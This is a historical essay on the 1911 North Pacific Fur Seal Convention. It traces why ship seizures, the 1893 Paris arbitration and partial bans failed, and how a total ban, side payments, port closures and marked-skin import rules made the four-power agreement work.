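# The 1911 Fur Seal Convention: why it lasted thirty years, and what it implies for agreements on AI

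## What was being hunted, by whom, and why was it a problem?

The North Pacific Fur Seal Convention was a treaty between the United States, Great Britain (which conducted Canada's foreign relations), Japan and Russia. Their delegates signed it in Washington on 7 July 1911, after decades of quarrelling over who could hunt the seals and where.

Under the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, the four governments each forbade their citizens and ships to engage in pelagic sealing, the killing, capturing or pursuing of fur seals at sea. The ban covered the North Pacific above the thirtieth parallel, which runs from just south of Japan's main islands to Baja California. They also closed their ports to pelagic sealers and their markets to any skin without an official mark from the country that owned the breeding grounds. Killing on land could continue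 under the control of the government that owned each island, and those governments agreed to give the others a share of the skins. The Convention took effect on 15 December 1911. It lasted a little under thirty years, ending on 23 October 1941, a year after Japan gave notice (Herrington, *U.S. participation in conservation of international fishery resources*, 1955).

### The seal

Northern fur seals spend most of the year in the open ocean and come ashore to breed on only a few islands, at sites called rookeries. Three places mattered to the fur trade in 1911: the United States' Pribilof Islands in the Bering Sea, Russia's Commander Islands off Kamchatka, and tiny Robben Island off Sakhalin, which Japan then held.

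People wanted the seals' fur, which is very dense. *Conservation Plan for the Eastern Pacific Stock of Northern Fur Seal (Laaqudax̂)* (Musbach, Brost and colleagues, 2024), a US government review of the species, gives a figure of about 46,500 fibers per square centimeter. It also describes the breeding season. Adult males come ashore from May and fight for territories, which they hold for about six weeks without eating, losing roughly a third of their weight. Pregnant females start to arrive around mid-June. Each gives birth to a single pup within two days of landing and mates again within about another week. For about four months, she then alternates between feeding at sea and coming ashore for a day or two to nurse.

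The seals start to leave their breeding beaches in November. They rarely touch land again until the following summer, and females and young males may swim as far as California, according to the Alaska Department of Fish and Game's *Northern Fur Seal*. So a herd that breeds on one country's beaches spends much of its life in international waters.

Most male seals are not needed for breeding, because a successful bull mates with many females and a small number of bulls can keep nearly all the females pregnant. A male rarely holds a territory before the age of ten. The herd cannot spare females in the same way, because each produces at most one pup a year, starting at four to six years old.

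### Killing on land and killing at sea

On the Pribilofs, Aleut workers drove groups of young males, known as bachelors, off the beaches where they rested apart from the breeding animals. The workers picked out the three-year-olds, whose pelts were worth the most. Henry Wood Elliott, an artist and naturalist whom the US Treasury sent to the islands in the 1870s, concluded that they could yield 100,000 bachelors a year, as NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* recounts. (NOAA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, is the US agency now responsible for the seals.)

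For nearly two decades they did yield about that many. But killing seals on a beach was not automatically sustainable. Musbach and colleagues report that in 1868 and 1869, just after the United States bought Alaska, several companies landed on the islands and killed as many as 329,000 seals in two seasons. Land hunting did make it possible to be selective, because workers could see which animals they were killing. A government that owned the beach could also limit the number killed and expect to find the survivors' offspring there in later years.

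Hunters at sea had much less control. The best contemporary evidence comes from an 1897 conference, which *Messrs. Hamlin and Jordan to Mr. Sherman* describes in a report to the US Secretary of State. Hamlin and Jordan, the American delegates, agreed on a joint statement of facts with a British delegate, D'Arcy Wentworth Thompson, and a Canadian one, James Macoun. The statement is unusually credible because two of its four signers represented the side that was doing the pelagic sealing.

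All four accepted that pelagic sealing killed males and females indiscriminately. An American official examined the catch of one schooner, the *Dora Siewerd*, in the Bering Sea in 1895 and found that 62.3% of the seals were female. A Canadian official found 84.2% on the same ship the next year. These figures come from a single ship, and the delegates noted that the proportions could be very different in other places and seasons. They also pointed out that the Americans were partly responsible, because killing males on the islands left a larger share of females among the seals in the water.

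Killing a female seal did far more harm to the herd than killing a surplus male. A female feeding in the Bering Sea in summer has often left a pup on shore, and she may already be pregnant with next year's. NOAA therefore counts three seals lost for every female shot. That is right for a nursing, pregnant mother, but it overstates the average loss, because the catch also included young females that were not pregnant and mothers that had already lost their pups. The delegates also estimated that between half and two-thirds of all pups died before the age of three. Counting only the young that would have reached that age, the loss for each nursing mother killed was closer to two seals than three.

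The pelagic fleet sold 279,396 skins between 1872 and 1889, but Musbach and colleagues caution that nobody knows how many more seals the crews hit but never recovered. Every figure for the catch at sea is therefore a minimum.

The 1897 delegates attached a table of the kill for each year since 1871. A few of its rows are enough to show the change:

| Year | Killed on land | Killed at sea |
|---|---|---|
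| 1871 | 102,960 | 16,911 |
| 1881 | 105,063 | 10,382 |
| 1889 | 102,617 | 29,858 |
| 1891 | 12,040 | 59,568 |
| 1894 | 16,270 | 61,838 |
| 1897 | 20,890 | 25,079 |

The fall in the land kill between 1889 and 1891 exaggerates the decline of the herd, because a temporary agreement restricted killing on the islands from 1891 to 1893. The later figures are better evidence of decline. In 1896 the workers kept driving seals until 27 July and took 28,964 of the right age and sex. The delegates saw no reason to think they could have taken a great many more. On rookeries where observers counted pups in both 1896 and 1897, the number fell by 9% or 12%, depending on whose count one uses.

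The herd's original size is uncertain. In 1872 Elliott estimated it at about four million seals, which is probably much too high. US scientists later estimated that the Pribilofs could support at most 2.2 million. The delegates of 1897 had no reliable early counts, so they inferred from the catches that the islands had once yielded three to five times as many seals as they did then. They put the number of remaining breeding females at between 130,000 and 160,000.

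The delegates wrote that sealing at sea could not wipe out the seals as long as the islands stayed protected, but it could make them nearly worthless. They accepted that hunters could kill some females every year without shrinking the herd, provided the number stayed below the herd's natural increase. Recent catches had far exceeded that limit. The catch at sea was now falling even faster than the herd, however, and the delegates saw a tendency toward a balance in which the herd would stop shrinking. The herd already gave "an inconsiderable return" to both the company that leased the islands and the owners of the ships. By this account, the problem was mainly that the two industries were ruining each other.

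A later U.S. program provided some further evidence of how important females were to the herd. Between 1956 and 1968, the United States had about 315,000 females killed on land, aiming for a smaller but more productive herd. The number of pups dropped immediately, and the herd never became more productive.

### What each government had at stake

The United States had the most to lose because it owned the largest herd and earned royalties from the company it leased the sealing rights to. Russia was in much the same position with a smaller herd. Both governments had already forbidden their own people to hunt seals at sea, the United States in 1897, so a general ban would protect their valuable herds without reducing their own people's catch.

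Canada had no rookeries, so its sealers could get skins only at sea. A ban on sealing at sea without compensation would have ended their whole business and given Canada nothing in return. This helps explain why Britain, deferring to Canadian wishes, spent years rejecting American proposals.

Japan had breeding grounds of its own, but few seals used them. Its sealers started hunting the American herd in 1901, and within a few years 30 to 50 Japanese vessels were working in the Bering Sea each season. These details come from *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, an editorial that the American Journal of International Law published soon after the signing. It openly favors the American case, but nothing in this part of its account looks contentious.

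The Convention gives a rough idea of how unequal in size the herds were. It set a minimum for each herd, below which the owner could stop the killing and owe the other governments nothing. The minimum was 100,000 seals for the American islands, 18,000 for the Russian and 6,500 for the Japanese. These figures suggest how small the negotiators thought each herd would be if it were badly depleted, though they weren't population estimates.

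### Why no government could fix it alone

The United States had no authority to order foreign ships to stop hunting its seals on the high seas. Ships there are under the jurisdiction of their flag state, the country in which they are registered, and in 1893 an arbitration tribunal in Paris had ruled that the United States had no jurisdiction over foreign sealers in those waters.

This made the herds what economists call an *open access* resource, one that anyone may take from and nobody can keep others from using. A Canadian captain who spared a female a hundred miles from the Pribilofs could not stop the next schooner's crew from shooting her.

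Open access encourages *free riding*, in which a state benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. After Congress banned Americans from pelagic sealing in 1897, Canadian crews could keep hunting the same herd with fewer competitors.

A related weakness of partial agreements is *leakage*, the movement of a restricted activity to states or places that the restriction does not cover. The Paris tribunal's rules, which included a sixty-mile protected zone around the Pribilofs, bound British and American sealers. Japan had taken no part in the case, so ships under its flag could hunt where their Canadian rivals could not. It's hard to say how much of the Japanese fleet's growth was due to this advantage, and some might have happened anyway, but by then a ban that left out Japan would have been useless.

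One remedy is a *side payment*, which is money, goods or a share of the proceeds given to a state so that it is better off joining an agreement. In 1911 the United States promised Canada and Japan a share of the sealskins taken each year on the Pribilof Islands.

The payment also had to give Japan and Britain a reason to comply after signing, because no court or police force could make them. The agreement had to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party would choose to join and obey it without being forced to. Japan, for example, would keep its sealers at home if its share of the skins from a recovering herd was worth more than what they could catch at sea before the agreement collapsed.

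### Was it the first wildlife treaty?

NOAA's description of the Convention as "the first international treaty to address the issue of wildlife conservation," which many people have repeated, is wrong if taken literally.

Eleven years earlier, seven governments with possessions in Africa had signed the *Convention For The Preservation Of Wild Animals, Birds, And Fish In Africa* (1900) in London. They planned to ban the hunting of giraffes, gorillas, chimpanzees and several other animals, limit the killing of many more, and set up reserves. They also wanted to reduce the number of lions and crocodiles. But the treaty could take effect only after every signatory had ratified it. The British record, UK Parliament's *Convention between the United Kingdom, Congo Free State, France, Germany, Italy, Portugal*, lists only one ratification, by Italy in 1909, and gives no date of entry into force.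 The London treaty never became binding, so it doesn't contradict NOAA's claim if only binding treaties count.

A multilateral treaty protecting wild animals was in force six years before the fur seal treaty. In 1902 a group of European governments signed an agreement in Paris to protect birds that helped farmers, especially those that eat insects. They agreed to prohibit killing the listed birds or destroying their nests and eggs, according to ECOLEX's *Convention for the Protection of Birds Useful to Agriculture*, a summary in a database of environmental law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention for the protection of birds that are useful for agriculture* lists 6 December 1905 as the date the treaty took effect for France, Germany, Austria-Hungary and several others.

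The 1911 treaty protected seals for their fur, much as the 1902 treaty protected birds for the sake of crops. If that motive disqualifies the 1902 treaty as conservation, it disqualifies the 1911 treaty too. *The Game of Conservation* (Cioc 2009) argues that the major animal-protection treaties of the early twentieth century are better understood as hunting treaties. Its cases are African game, North American birds and whales, but the description also fits the fur seal agreement.

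Herrington makes a narrower claim that holds up much better: before the Convention, no international agreement had succeeded in rebuilding a major stock of animals on the high seas and keeping it productive. The restriction to the high seas matters because the birds' nests that the Europeans protected were on their own territory, where each government could enforce its own laws, while the seals swam where none of the four could command the others' ships. The word "succeeded" matters because there had been earlier attempts to protect these seals at sea, including the Paris rules of 1893. In 1897 the United States, Japan and Russia also signed a *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*, but it never took effect because it required Britain to join, and Britain refused.

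## Why did ship seizures, arbitration and partial bans fail?

### Seizing ships

At first, the United States treated sealing at sea as a crime under American law. An act of 1870 made it illegal to kill fur seals in Alaska or its waters without the government's permission. According to *Canadian Questions. Alaskan Fur Seals* (Anderson, 1906), a history of the dispute prepared for the State Department, the extent of those waters hardly mattered until about 1883, when schooners began hunting in the Bering Sea.

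In April 1886 the Treasury ordered its patrol captains to seize any ship they caught breaking this law. On 1 August an American officer seized the Canadian schooner *Thornton*. *Mr. Gresham to Mr. Bayard*, an 1893 letter from the Secretary of State, includes a copy of the court filing against the ship. In it, the government's lawyer alleged that the crew had been killing seals in "that portion of Bering Sea belonging to the said district," meaning Alaska.

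The United States claimed that Russia had controlled the Bering Sea and had sold it the legal rights over most of that sea, along with Alaska, in 1867. If so, American law applied far beyond the three miles from shore that governments usually treated as their own waters. Some American officials doubted this claim. Phelps, the American minister in London, wanted the seizures to continue but did not think the United States could treat the Bering Sea as a closed sea. He preferred to argue that the Canadians' way of hunting was itself illegitimate.

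The seizures did not deter the fleet. Sealers took 23,040 seals from the American herd in 1885, the year before the seizures started, and 40,814 in 1890. Rising prices help explain why they kept coming. A skin taken at sea sold in London for $6.50 in 1885 and $15.25 in 1890.

Between rounds of seizures, the governments came close to a deal. In August 1887 the United States invited six other governments to help protect the seals, setting aside the question of who owned them. By February 1888 Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, had agreed to ban sealing at sea from 15 April to 1 November in a large part of the Bering Sea. The ban would have covered nearly all the time the seals spent near the islands. Russia asked to include its own islands, and Salisbury and Phelps agreed. Japan approved of the idea, provided the governments also protected seals and sea otters on its coasts. *Mr. Hubbard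 to Mr. Bayard*, sent from the American legation in Tokyo, reports that Japan's foreign minister asked in July 1888 to join the talks in London. The United States wanted to settle with Britain and Russia first.

Then Canada objected, and Salisbury would not sign without Canadian consent. Anderson notes that the objection came almost immediately after a US Senate committee had reported against an unrelated fisheries treaty with Britain. The timing is his only evidence that Canada was retaliating, so that motive is a guess. Canada had enough reason to object without it, since the closed season would have kept its sealers out of the Bering Sea for nearly the whole hunting season.

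The United States seized no foreign ships in the Bering Sea during the 1888 season but resumed seizures in 1889. Britain protested and demanded arbitration, and in June 1891 the two governments agreed to close the eastern Bering Sea to their own sealers until the arbitrators ruled.

### What the Paris tribunal decided

Seven arbitrators met in Paris in 1893. The United States and Britain had each named two, and the heads of state of France, Italy, and Sweden and Norway had each named one.

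The arbitrators agreed unanimously that the United States had inherited all of Russia's rights east of the 1867 boundary, but those rights were small. In 1821 Russia had claimed jurisdiction up to 100 Italian miles from its coasts, but in treaties with the United States and Britain a few years later it accepted a limit of a cannon shot from shore. Six of the seven arbitrators found that after those treaties Russia had never exercised exclusive control beyond ordinary territorial waters. One of the six was John Marshall Harlan, a US Supreme Court justice appointed as an arbitrator by the American president.

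The other American argument was that the seals were property, like domestic animals, because they returned to the same land every year and their owner could take the increase without depleting the herd. A majority of five arbitrators, which included neither American, rejected this and held that the United States had no right to own or protect the seals once they swam more than three miles from its shores.

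Russia had already undercut the American case by agreeing, while the tribunal was sitting, to pay Britain an indemnity for British sealing ships it had seized on its own side of the Bering Sea. When Gresham complained, the Russian minister answered that the United States had refused to let Russia take part in the arbitration, so Russia had to look after itself. Russia then declined to compensate American sealers whose ships it had also seized, saying that the United States had itself argued in Paris that Russia had the right to make such seizures.

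The seizures failed because the United States had no legal authority over the ships it seized. It eventually paid Britain $473,151 in damages and recovered part of that by selling the ships.

The arbitrators also had to write rules for protecting the seals, since the United States could not do so alone. The American side contended that the arbitration treaty required whatever rules the seals' preservation demanded, as Harlan, in *Opinions of Mr Justice Harlan at the Conference in Paris*, explained to his colleagues. The majority adopted something milder:

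- Nobody could hunt within 60 nautical miles of the Pribilofs at any time.
- From 1 May to 31 July, nobody could hunt on the high seas north of the thirty-fifth parallel on the American side of the Pacific.
- Only licensed sailing ships could hunt, and their captains had to record the date, place, number and sex of their catch.
- Crews could not use nets, explosives or firearms, except for shotguns outside the Bering Sea.

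"Nobody" here means no British or American sealer, because the tribunal could bind only the two governments that had set it up by treaty. According to the headnotes in the United Nations' *Award between the United States and the United Kingdom* (2007), a reprint of the decision, common rules beyond territorial waters would need other states' agreement.

Britain had warned of this problem in December 1891, while the two sides were still negotiating the terms of the arbitration. Its ambassador said British and American sealers could evade any rules "by simply hoisting a flag of a nonadhering power." Secretary of State James Blaine thought the danger was remote. A voyage from France or Germany would be nearly 20,000 miles, he wrote, and Russia would not want to harm its own herd. In Anderson's summary, his replies covered European and American flags but not Japan's. Ten years after this exchange,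 Japanese schooners were hunting near the Pribilofs. Blaine also wrongly recalled that Japan and Russia had answered the invitation of 1887 with "languid indifference." Both had welcomed it and asked for wider protection than the United States had proposed.

### Why the rules made so little difference

In 1894, the first year the rules applied, sealers around the North Pacific took about 142,000 skins, more than in any earlier season. The Bering Sea catch was about 8,000 higher than the previous record, set in 1891.

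Part of the reason is that the award loosened the existing restrictions. The temporary agreement had closed the eastern Bering Sea completely. The Paris rules reopened it from August, beyond the 60-mile zone, when mothers were still feeding at sea while their pups waited on shore, as they did through September. The United States later proposed closing the sea in August and September instead, or enlarging the zone so that nursing females could feed safely. Enforcement also came late. Congress and Parliament passed the necessary laws only in April 1894, and the British order putting them into effect followed in July, when the closed season was nearly over.

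The rules were to be reviewed every five years but stay in force until both governments agreed to change them, so neither could tighten them alone. This favored Britain, which was always the side that wanted fewer restrictions.

The Bering Sea closures also pushed ships to the Asian side of the Pacific. Until 1891, hardly anyone had hunted seals at sea there, although foreign crews had raided the breeding beaches. In 1892, eight American schooners took between 12,000 and 14,000 seals off Japan. The next year, 22 Canadian and 31 American ships took about 55,000. Most of these seals belonged to the Russian herd, which passes Japan on its migration.

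Two of Anderson's tables allow an estimate of the size of the shift. One gives the number of skins from all sealing at sea in the North Pacific that the main London dealer sold each year. The other gives the catch at sea from the American herd. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a figure for the Asian side, which is rough because some skins went elsewhere and some probably sold a year late.

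| Year | All skins taken at sea and sold in London | Taken at sea from the American herd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 47,467 | 40,814 | 6,653 |
| 1891 | 63,733 | 59,568 | 4,165 |
| 1892 | 72,973 | 46,642 | 26,331 |
| 1893 | 106,368 | 30,812 | 75,556 |
| 1894 | 135,686 | 61,838 | 73,848 |
| 1895 | 102,460 | 56,291 | 46,169 |
| 1897 | 40,280 | 24,321 | 15,959 |

Closing the Bering Sea helped the American herd, and the catch from it fell by almost half between 1891 and 1893. But the catch on the Asian side of the Pacific rose by much more than the American catch fell. Some crews would probably have found the Asian grounds eventually, but the timing strongly suggests that the closure was a large part of the cause.

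Russia made separate agreements with Britain in 1893 and the United States in 1894 that kept sealers 30 miles from its islands. The seals fed farther out, so these agreements had much the same defect as the Paris zone.

### Britain refuses to extend the rules

The three neutral arbitrators had partly foreseen this. Their first draft applied the closed season to the whole North Pacific above the thirty-fifth parallel, because they thought it unfair to drive British and American sealers into Russian and Japanese waters. Lord Hannen, one of the British arbitrators, objected that Russia and Japan would get this protection without giving anything in return. The tribunal's president gave way because he did not want to weaken the British and American governments' position in later negotiations with Russia and Japan.

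Japan and Russia then said they would join only if the rules covered the wider area. Japan's minister in Washington said in October 1893 that his government could not fairly be expected to keep its people out of American waters while British and American crews hunted in Japanese ones. Russia took the same position. The United States was willing to extend the rules, and Britain seemed to favor this for a while but never consented.

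In August 1894 the two governments sent a joint invitation to more than a dozen others. Italy and Portugal accepted, but they had nothing to give up, since Anderson's catch tables list no ships from either country. Belgium, Denmark and Germany replied that none of their ships hunted there, so they saw no need for a law.

The United States kept asking Britain for tighter rules. In January 1895 it proposed extending the existing ones to Asia and closing the Bering Sea while scientists studied the herds. Britain replied that the matter was not so urgent and that the larger catch off Japan was no serious threat to the Pribilof seals. When Russia tried to open talks in 1896, Salisbury wanted to send a naturalist to Russia's islands first. In 1897 he said there was no indisputable evidence of a recent decline. He added that many owners of sealing ships were close to bankruptcy, and that a one-year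 ban would probably ruin them unless the United States paid compensation.

The British arguments had some merit. Earlier American predictions that the herd was about to disappear had been wrong, and the experts' joint statement later in 1897 supported Britain's position on extinction. But a shrunken herd was reason enough to revise the rules. *The North Pacific Sealing Convention* gives a simpler explanation for Britain's refusal to extend the rules: Canadian sealers wanted to hunt the Russian and Japanese herds, and London deferred to them.

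That explanation fits the years around 1893 well but later years less well, because only eleven Canadian ships hunted off Japan in 1897 and only one in 1898. By then Canada was mainly protecting its access to the American herd.

### Two bans in 1897

In the summer of 1897 the United States sent John W. Foster, a former Secretary of State, to Europe to arrange a conference of all four powers. Foster and the Russians agreed that if Britain stayed away or refused a complete ban, the United States, Russia and Japan would stop their own people from sealing at sea and close their ports to anyone else who did it.

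Britain first seemed to accept the conference but then stayed away, objecting that Russia and Japan had no direct interest in the Pribilof herd. The United States therefore hosted two meetings that autumn, one of British, Canadian and American experts and one of American, Russian and Japanese diplomats.

The fallback collapsed because Japan would not stop unless Britain did. Japan's delegates explained that foreign consuls still had jurisdiction over their own citizens in Japan, so the government could not keep Canadian crews from using its ports and would be restraining its own sealers while foreigners carried on. Japan's breeding grounds were already ruined, public opinion favored deep-sea fishing, and Japanese owners had built ships in good faith under a law that encouraged them. Japan also worried that Britain might hold out for money, and it obtained a written American promise of equal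 treatment if that happened.

Three governments signed the resulting *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter* on 6 November 1897. It would have banned killing seals in the open North Pacific for one year, but it would take effect only once Britain joined. Britain had the most to lose and had been offered nothing in return, and in January 1898 Salisbury declined. He said that the ban would seriously injure Canadians, that the seals didn't need it, and that it put no limit on killing by the American company on the Pribilofs. The text did lack such a limit, although the United States had offered in other talks to suspend that killing.

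The United States went ahead on its own with an act of 29 December 1897, which forbade Americans to hunt seals at sea anywhere in the North Pacific north of the thirty-fifth parallel, including on the Asian side. The act also banned imports of skins taken that way.

The American law did not reduce the killing, at least at first. The catch at sea rose from 24,321 in 1897 to 28,142 in 1898 and 35,315 in 1900. Anderson's figures come from a different source after 1897, so the comparison is not exact. The price of these skins also more than doubled between 1898 and 1900, which would have drawn out more Canadian ships even without the law. Still, the law left sealers from other countries free to take the seals that Americans gave up. Some Americans were also rumored to have kept their money in the business under British or Japanese flags.

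### Talks with Canada, 1898 to 1905

Britain and the United States next referred the question to a Joint High Commission, which they set up in 1898 to resolve all their outstanding disputes over Canada. Its members nearly settled it. They agreed that Canadians would give up sealing at sea in exchange for a cash payment and a yearly share of the proceeds from the islands, and left only the amounts blank in their draft.

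The commissioners deadlocked over the border between Alaska and Canada, not over the seals, and adjourned in 1899 without settling anything. Foster had warned about this two years earlier, when he complained that Canada wanted to tie the seals to tariffs and fisheries and make them "await the fate of all these matters."

After the two countries agreed in January 1903 on a way to settle the border, Secretary of State John Hay sent Britain the commission's draft again, almost unchanged. According to the editorial *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, Britain was unwilling to consider it. Anderson, who had the State Department's files, says Britain never replied, probably because its ambassador died that autumn. His version is more specific and seems more likely. The two accounts may not be independent, since Anderson sat on the board of the journal that published the editorial.

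In February 1905 Hay proposed a smaller change. He wanted to move the closed season from May, June and July to July, August and September, so that sealers would kill fewer mothers with pups waiting on shore. A Canadian official asked the Victoria Sealing Company, which owned nearly the whole Canadian fleet, whether it would accept. The directors refused, and in October Britain told the United States that further restrictions would destroy the industry. The same owners would not accept tighter rules without compensation, but they had been offering since 1898 to sell their ships and quit.

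By this time the dispute was costing the United States more than its Treasury earned from the seals. An official estimate put the cost of patrols, agents, arbitration, damages and related expenses at about $3.6 million for 1890 to 1901. The company leasing the islands paid the government about $2.9 million from 1890 to early 1906. This comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because the cost includes the pay of crews the government might have employed anyway, and the revenue leaves out import duties on finished sealskins.

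### Japan enters the Bering Sea

In 1881 Japan had a herd of about 22,000 seals on the Kurile Islands, to its north. Canadian and American crews raided the beaches repeatedly, and by 1896 there were probably no more than 50 seals left. Japan had passed laws to protect the seals, but it could not punish foreigners who broke them. Anderson believed that the agreement under discussion in 1888 might still have saved the herd.

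Japan had few seals of its own left to protect, so its government helped its people hunt other countries' seals. A new licensing law took effect in 1896, and shipowners could collect a subsidy for deep-sea fishing. An American consular agent later reported that the subsidy was enough to pay all of a ship's expenses for a season. Japan's sealing fleet grew from 9 ships in 1896 to 19 in 1901, and its catch rose from 3,319 skins to about 7,000. Canadian crews, who had to sail much farther, gave up most of their hunting off Japan.

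In 1901 five Japanese ships appeared near the Pribilofs and took perhaps 60 seals. In 1903 the Japanese caught 2,222 there, and their fleet later grew to 30 to 50 ships a year. These crews could hunt in any month, use guns, and approach to within three miles of the islands. Canadian crews, who had to stay 60 miles away and use spears, complained that the Japanese guns frightened the seals and made them harder to spear.

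Some of the people on these ships were the ones the Paris rules were supposed to restrain. Japanese law required a Japanese captain, but on a number of ships he commanded only in port, and a Canadian or American "navigator" took over at sea. Several men from Victoria, the Canadian fleet's home port, worked on the ships as navigators or hunters in 1906, though the American consul there put the number at no more than twenty. Two Americans in Japan lent the owners money, bought the catch and, according to a US naval officer, practically controlled the business. Japan had told its consuls in 1893 not to register foreign ships trying to evade the rules, but this did not stop foreigners from working on ships that really were Japanese.

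When the United States asked Japan to apply the Paris rules to its own sealers, Japan answered, as it had since 1893, that it would join an international arrangement that also protected its interests, but would not restrict its people until then.

Canadian sealers also went looking for seals where no rules applied to them. Several ships sailed for South America, and two brought back 5,795 skins in 1902. The yield of Uruguay's main seal island fell from an average of about 14,000 skins a year to about 2,000 by 1905. The company with hunting rights there blamed foreign raiders.

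Japan's arrival meant that a bargain between Britain and the United States alone could not work. It also weakened Canadian resistance. Canada's Pacific sealing fleet shrank from 54 ships in 1898 to about 41 in 1906, and 15 of those were idle. Victoria's Board of Trade had voted three to one in 1903 to oppose any end to sealing, but in 1905 the American consul found that local feeling had changed, partly because salmon and halibut fishing now offered other work. Anderson thought the Japanese might be bad for the seals but would probably "hasten the settlement."

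### The route to a four-power deal

Reaching an agreement still took five years. Japan gained Robben Island, a seal breeding ground, from Russia in 1905, though Japanese raiders had just killed most of the seals there. Anderson expected owning the island to give Japan a reason to protect seals, but at first it made no visible difference, and Japan reportedly raised its sealing subsidy that October.

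In early 1909 the United States invited Britain, Japan and Russia to a conference. Japan and Russia accepted. Britain, again deferring to Canada, insisted on settling Canada's terms with the United States first. That took nearly two years, partly because of a dispute over compensation.

Britain and the United States signed the *Treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1911) on 7 February 1911. Each would ban its people from sealing at sea on the American side of the North Pacific, and Canada would receive a share of the Pribilof skins. But neither provision would take effect until Britain, the United States, Japan and Russia had all ratified an agreement to ban sealing at sea for at least fifteen years in an area that included those waters.

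The treaty of 1897 had also depended on a government that had not signed it, but the bargaining had gone in a different order. Three powers agreed among themselves and then asked Britain to give up Canada's sealing industry. In 1911 Canada's terms were already settled, and only Russia and Japan had yet to sign. Russia had long wanted a general ban, and Japan had said for years that it would join one on the right terms. The condition also protected both signatories. Canada would not have to stop sealing while Japanese crews continued, and the United States would not have to share its skins with Canada while Japan depleted the seals around the islands.

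Delegates from the four governments met in Washington on 11 May 1911 and signed the Convention on 7 July. Britain and the United States exchanged ratifications of their February treaty the same day. That treaty then had to wait until all four governments ratified the Convention. Britain did so in August, Russia and Japan in early November, and the United States on 24 November, according to *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* (1911).

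## What did the 1911 convention forbid, and who enforced it?

### A ban with no season

Unlike the Paris rules, the 1911 Convention banned hunting seals at sea all year, with a narrow exemption for indigenous people. The ban in Article 1 of the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* applied to the Pacific north of the thirtieth parallel, including the seas of Okhotsk and Japan. This area included the Asian grounds where sealers had gone in the 1890s and extended five degrees farther south than the Paris rules. Article 9 defined the banned hunting to include pursuit, so a crew that chased seals broke the rule even if it caught none.

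A total ban is much easier to police than a season or a protected zone. Under the Paris rules, a Canadian schooner with a hold full of sealskins might be legal. An officer who boarded it in the Bering Sea in August had to work out whether the crew had killed the seals too early, too close to the islands or with guns. These judgments caused quarrels. After the 1895 season, Britain complained to the U.S. State Department that American patrols had searched and seized British ships "without sufficient cause." It enclosed a captain's account of how the Americans had examined his skins, and a list of ships they had boarded outside the 60-mile zone.

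A quota would have been no simpler. Someone would have had to add up every ship's catch, and a captain could have declared part of his catch in one port and sold the rest in another without declaring it.

Because the ban was total, sealskins on board were reason enough to suspect a ship of illegal sealing. The U.S. Congress (1912) relied on this in its act to carry out the Convention. If officers found a ship in the protected waters with sealskins or sealing gear on board, the court had to presume that the crew had been sealing illegally unless someone proved otherwise. This would be unfair under a seasonal rule, because honest sealers would carry the same gear to and from the hunt. The presumption applied only to ships under American jurisdiction, and the Convention didn't require the other governments to adopt it.

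A total ban also removed the need to guess how large a protected zone should be. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *The Fur Seals Convention* (1912), a report recommending the American act, noted that feeding seals usually swam three times as far from the Pribilofs as the 60-mile zone reached.

### What happened to a suspected ship

In 1914, an American patrol could have stopped a Canadian schooner hunting seals on the high seas near the Pribilofs, even though the schooner flew a British flag. The patrol could not have done so inside Canadian, Japanese or Russian territorial waters.

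Their options then depended on British law. An order printed in the Hongkong Government Gazette (1913) gave American, Japanese and Russian officers some of the powers that British naval officers had over British sealing ships. The Americans could examine the schooner and detain either the ship or its registration certificate. They could not hold individual crew members or order the captain to sail to a particular port, as a British officer could.

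They then had to hand over the schooner as soon as possible to a British warship or the nearest British authority. The American officer had to convince the British officer that there were reasonable grounds for the seizure, and provide enough evidence for a British court to take the case. If he failed, the British officer could release the schooner.

Only a British court could try the crew and impose a penalty. The United States would have to supply any witnesses and evidence under its control "with all reasonable promptitude."

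An American ship caught by a Japanese patrol would go through a similar process in reverse. Its crew would face trial in a federal court in Alaska, California, Oregon or Washington. The penalty was a fine of $200 to $2,000, up to six months in prison, or both. The owner would also lose the ship and everything on it, and losing the ship would probably have hurt most owners far more than the fine.

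This procedure avoided the legal problem that had defeated the American seizures of the 1880s. The Convention left the Paris tribunal's ruling on foreign sealers in place, but each government allowed the others to arrest its ships while keeping the power to decide whether anyone was guilty.

The weakness was that a government could be lenient with its own people. A Japanese court could have acquitted a Japanese captain on weak grounds or fined him a trivial amount. The other governments could have complained, but the Convention gave them no court of appeal and no right to retry him.

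The system also took time to set up. The Convention could not itself imprison anyone, so Article 6 required each government to pass the necessary laws, with suitable penalties. Congress passed its law on 24 August 1912, eight months after the Convention took effect. The law let foreign officers arrest American ships only after their own governments had given American officers the same power. Wilson (1913), in *Proclamations by the President of the United States*, declared on 31 May 1913 that Britain, Japan and Russia had done so.

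Until then, American law gave foreign officers no right to arrest American sealers. This probably did little harm, since the United States had banned its own people from pelagic sealing in 1897 and could arrest them itself. The power to arrest crews on Japanese ships mattered much more, but Wilson's proclamation gives no date for Japan's authorization, so it doesn't show whether American officers had that power during the 1912 season.

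### Closing ports and markets

The right of arrest covered only the people and ships of the four parties, so the convention gave them no right to seize sealing ships from any other country on the high seas.

Article 2 made such a voyage harder. Each government agreed to let no person or vessel use its ports, or any other part of its territory, for anything connected with pelagic sealing in the protected area. This applied to outsiders as well as to the parties' own sealers. The four governments controlled most of the North Pacific coast above the thirtieth parallel. The main exceptions were the coasts of China and Mexico, both far from the Bering Sea.

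Congress went further and forbade Americans to equip or supply a ship under any flag for pelagic sealing in these waters. That wording seems broad enough to cover much of what the two Americans in Japan did when they financed Japanese sealers. It also let the authorities act against a voyage before the ship left port.

In Article 3, the parties agreed to ban imports of all sealskins taken at sea in the protected area. They also agreed to keep out any skin from the American, Russian or Japanese herds unless the government that owned the breeding grounds had officially marked it and certified that it came from a legal kill.

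The marking requirement made the ban practical. A customs inspector in London could check whether a skin had the right mark, but could not easily tell whether the seal had been killed on a beach or a hundred miles out to sea. An importer could not get unmarked skins through by arguing that nobody had proved they were illegal.

The American version of the ban covered skins that were "raw, dressed, dyed, or manufactured," so it applied to finished coats as well as salted pelts. The government would confiscate any illegal skin brought into the country, so the owner could not take it to another country instead.

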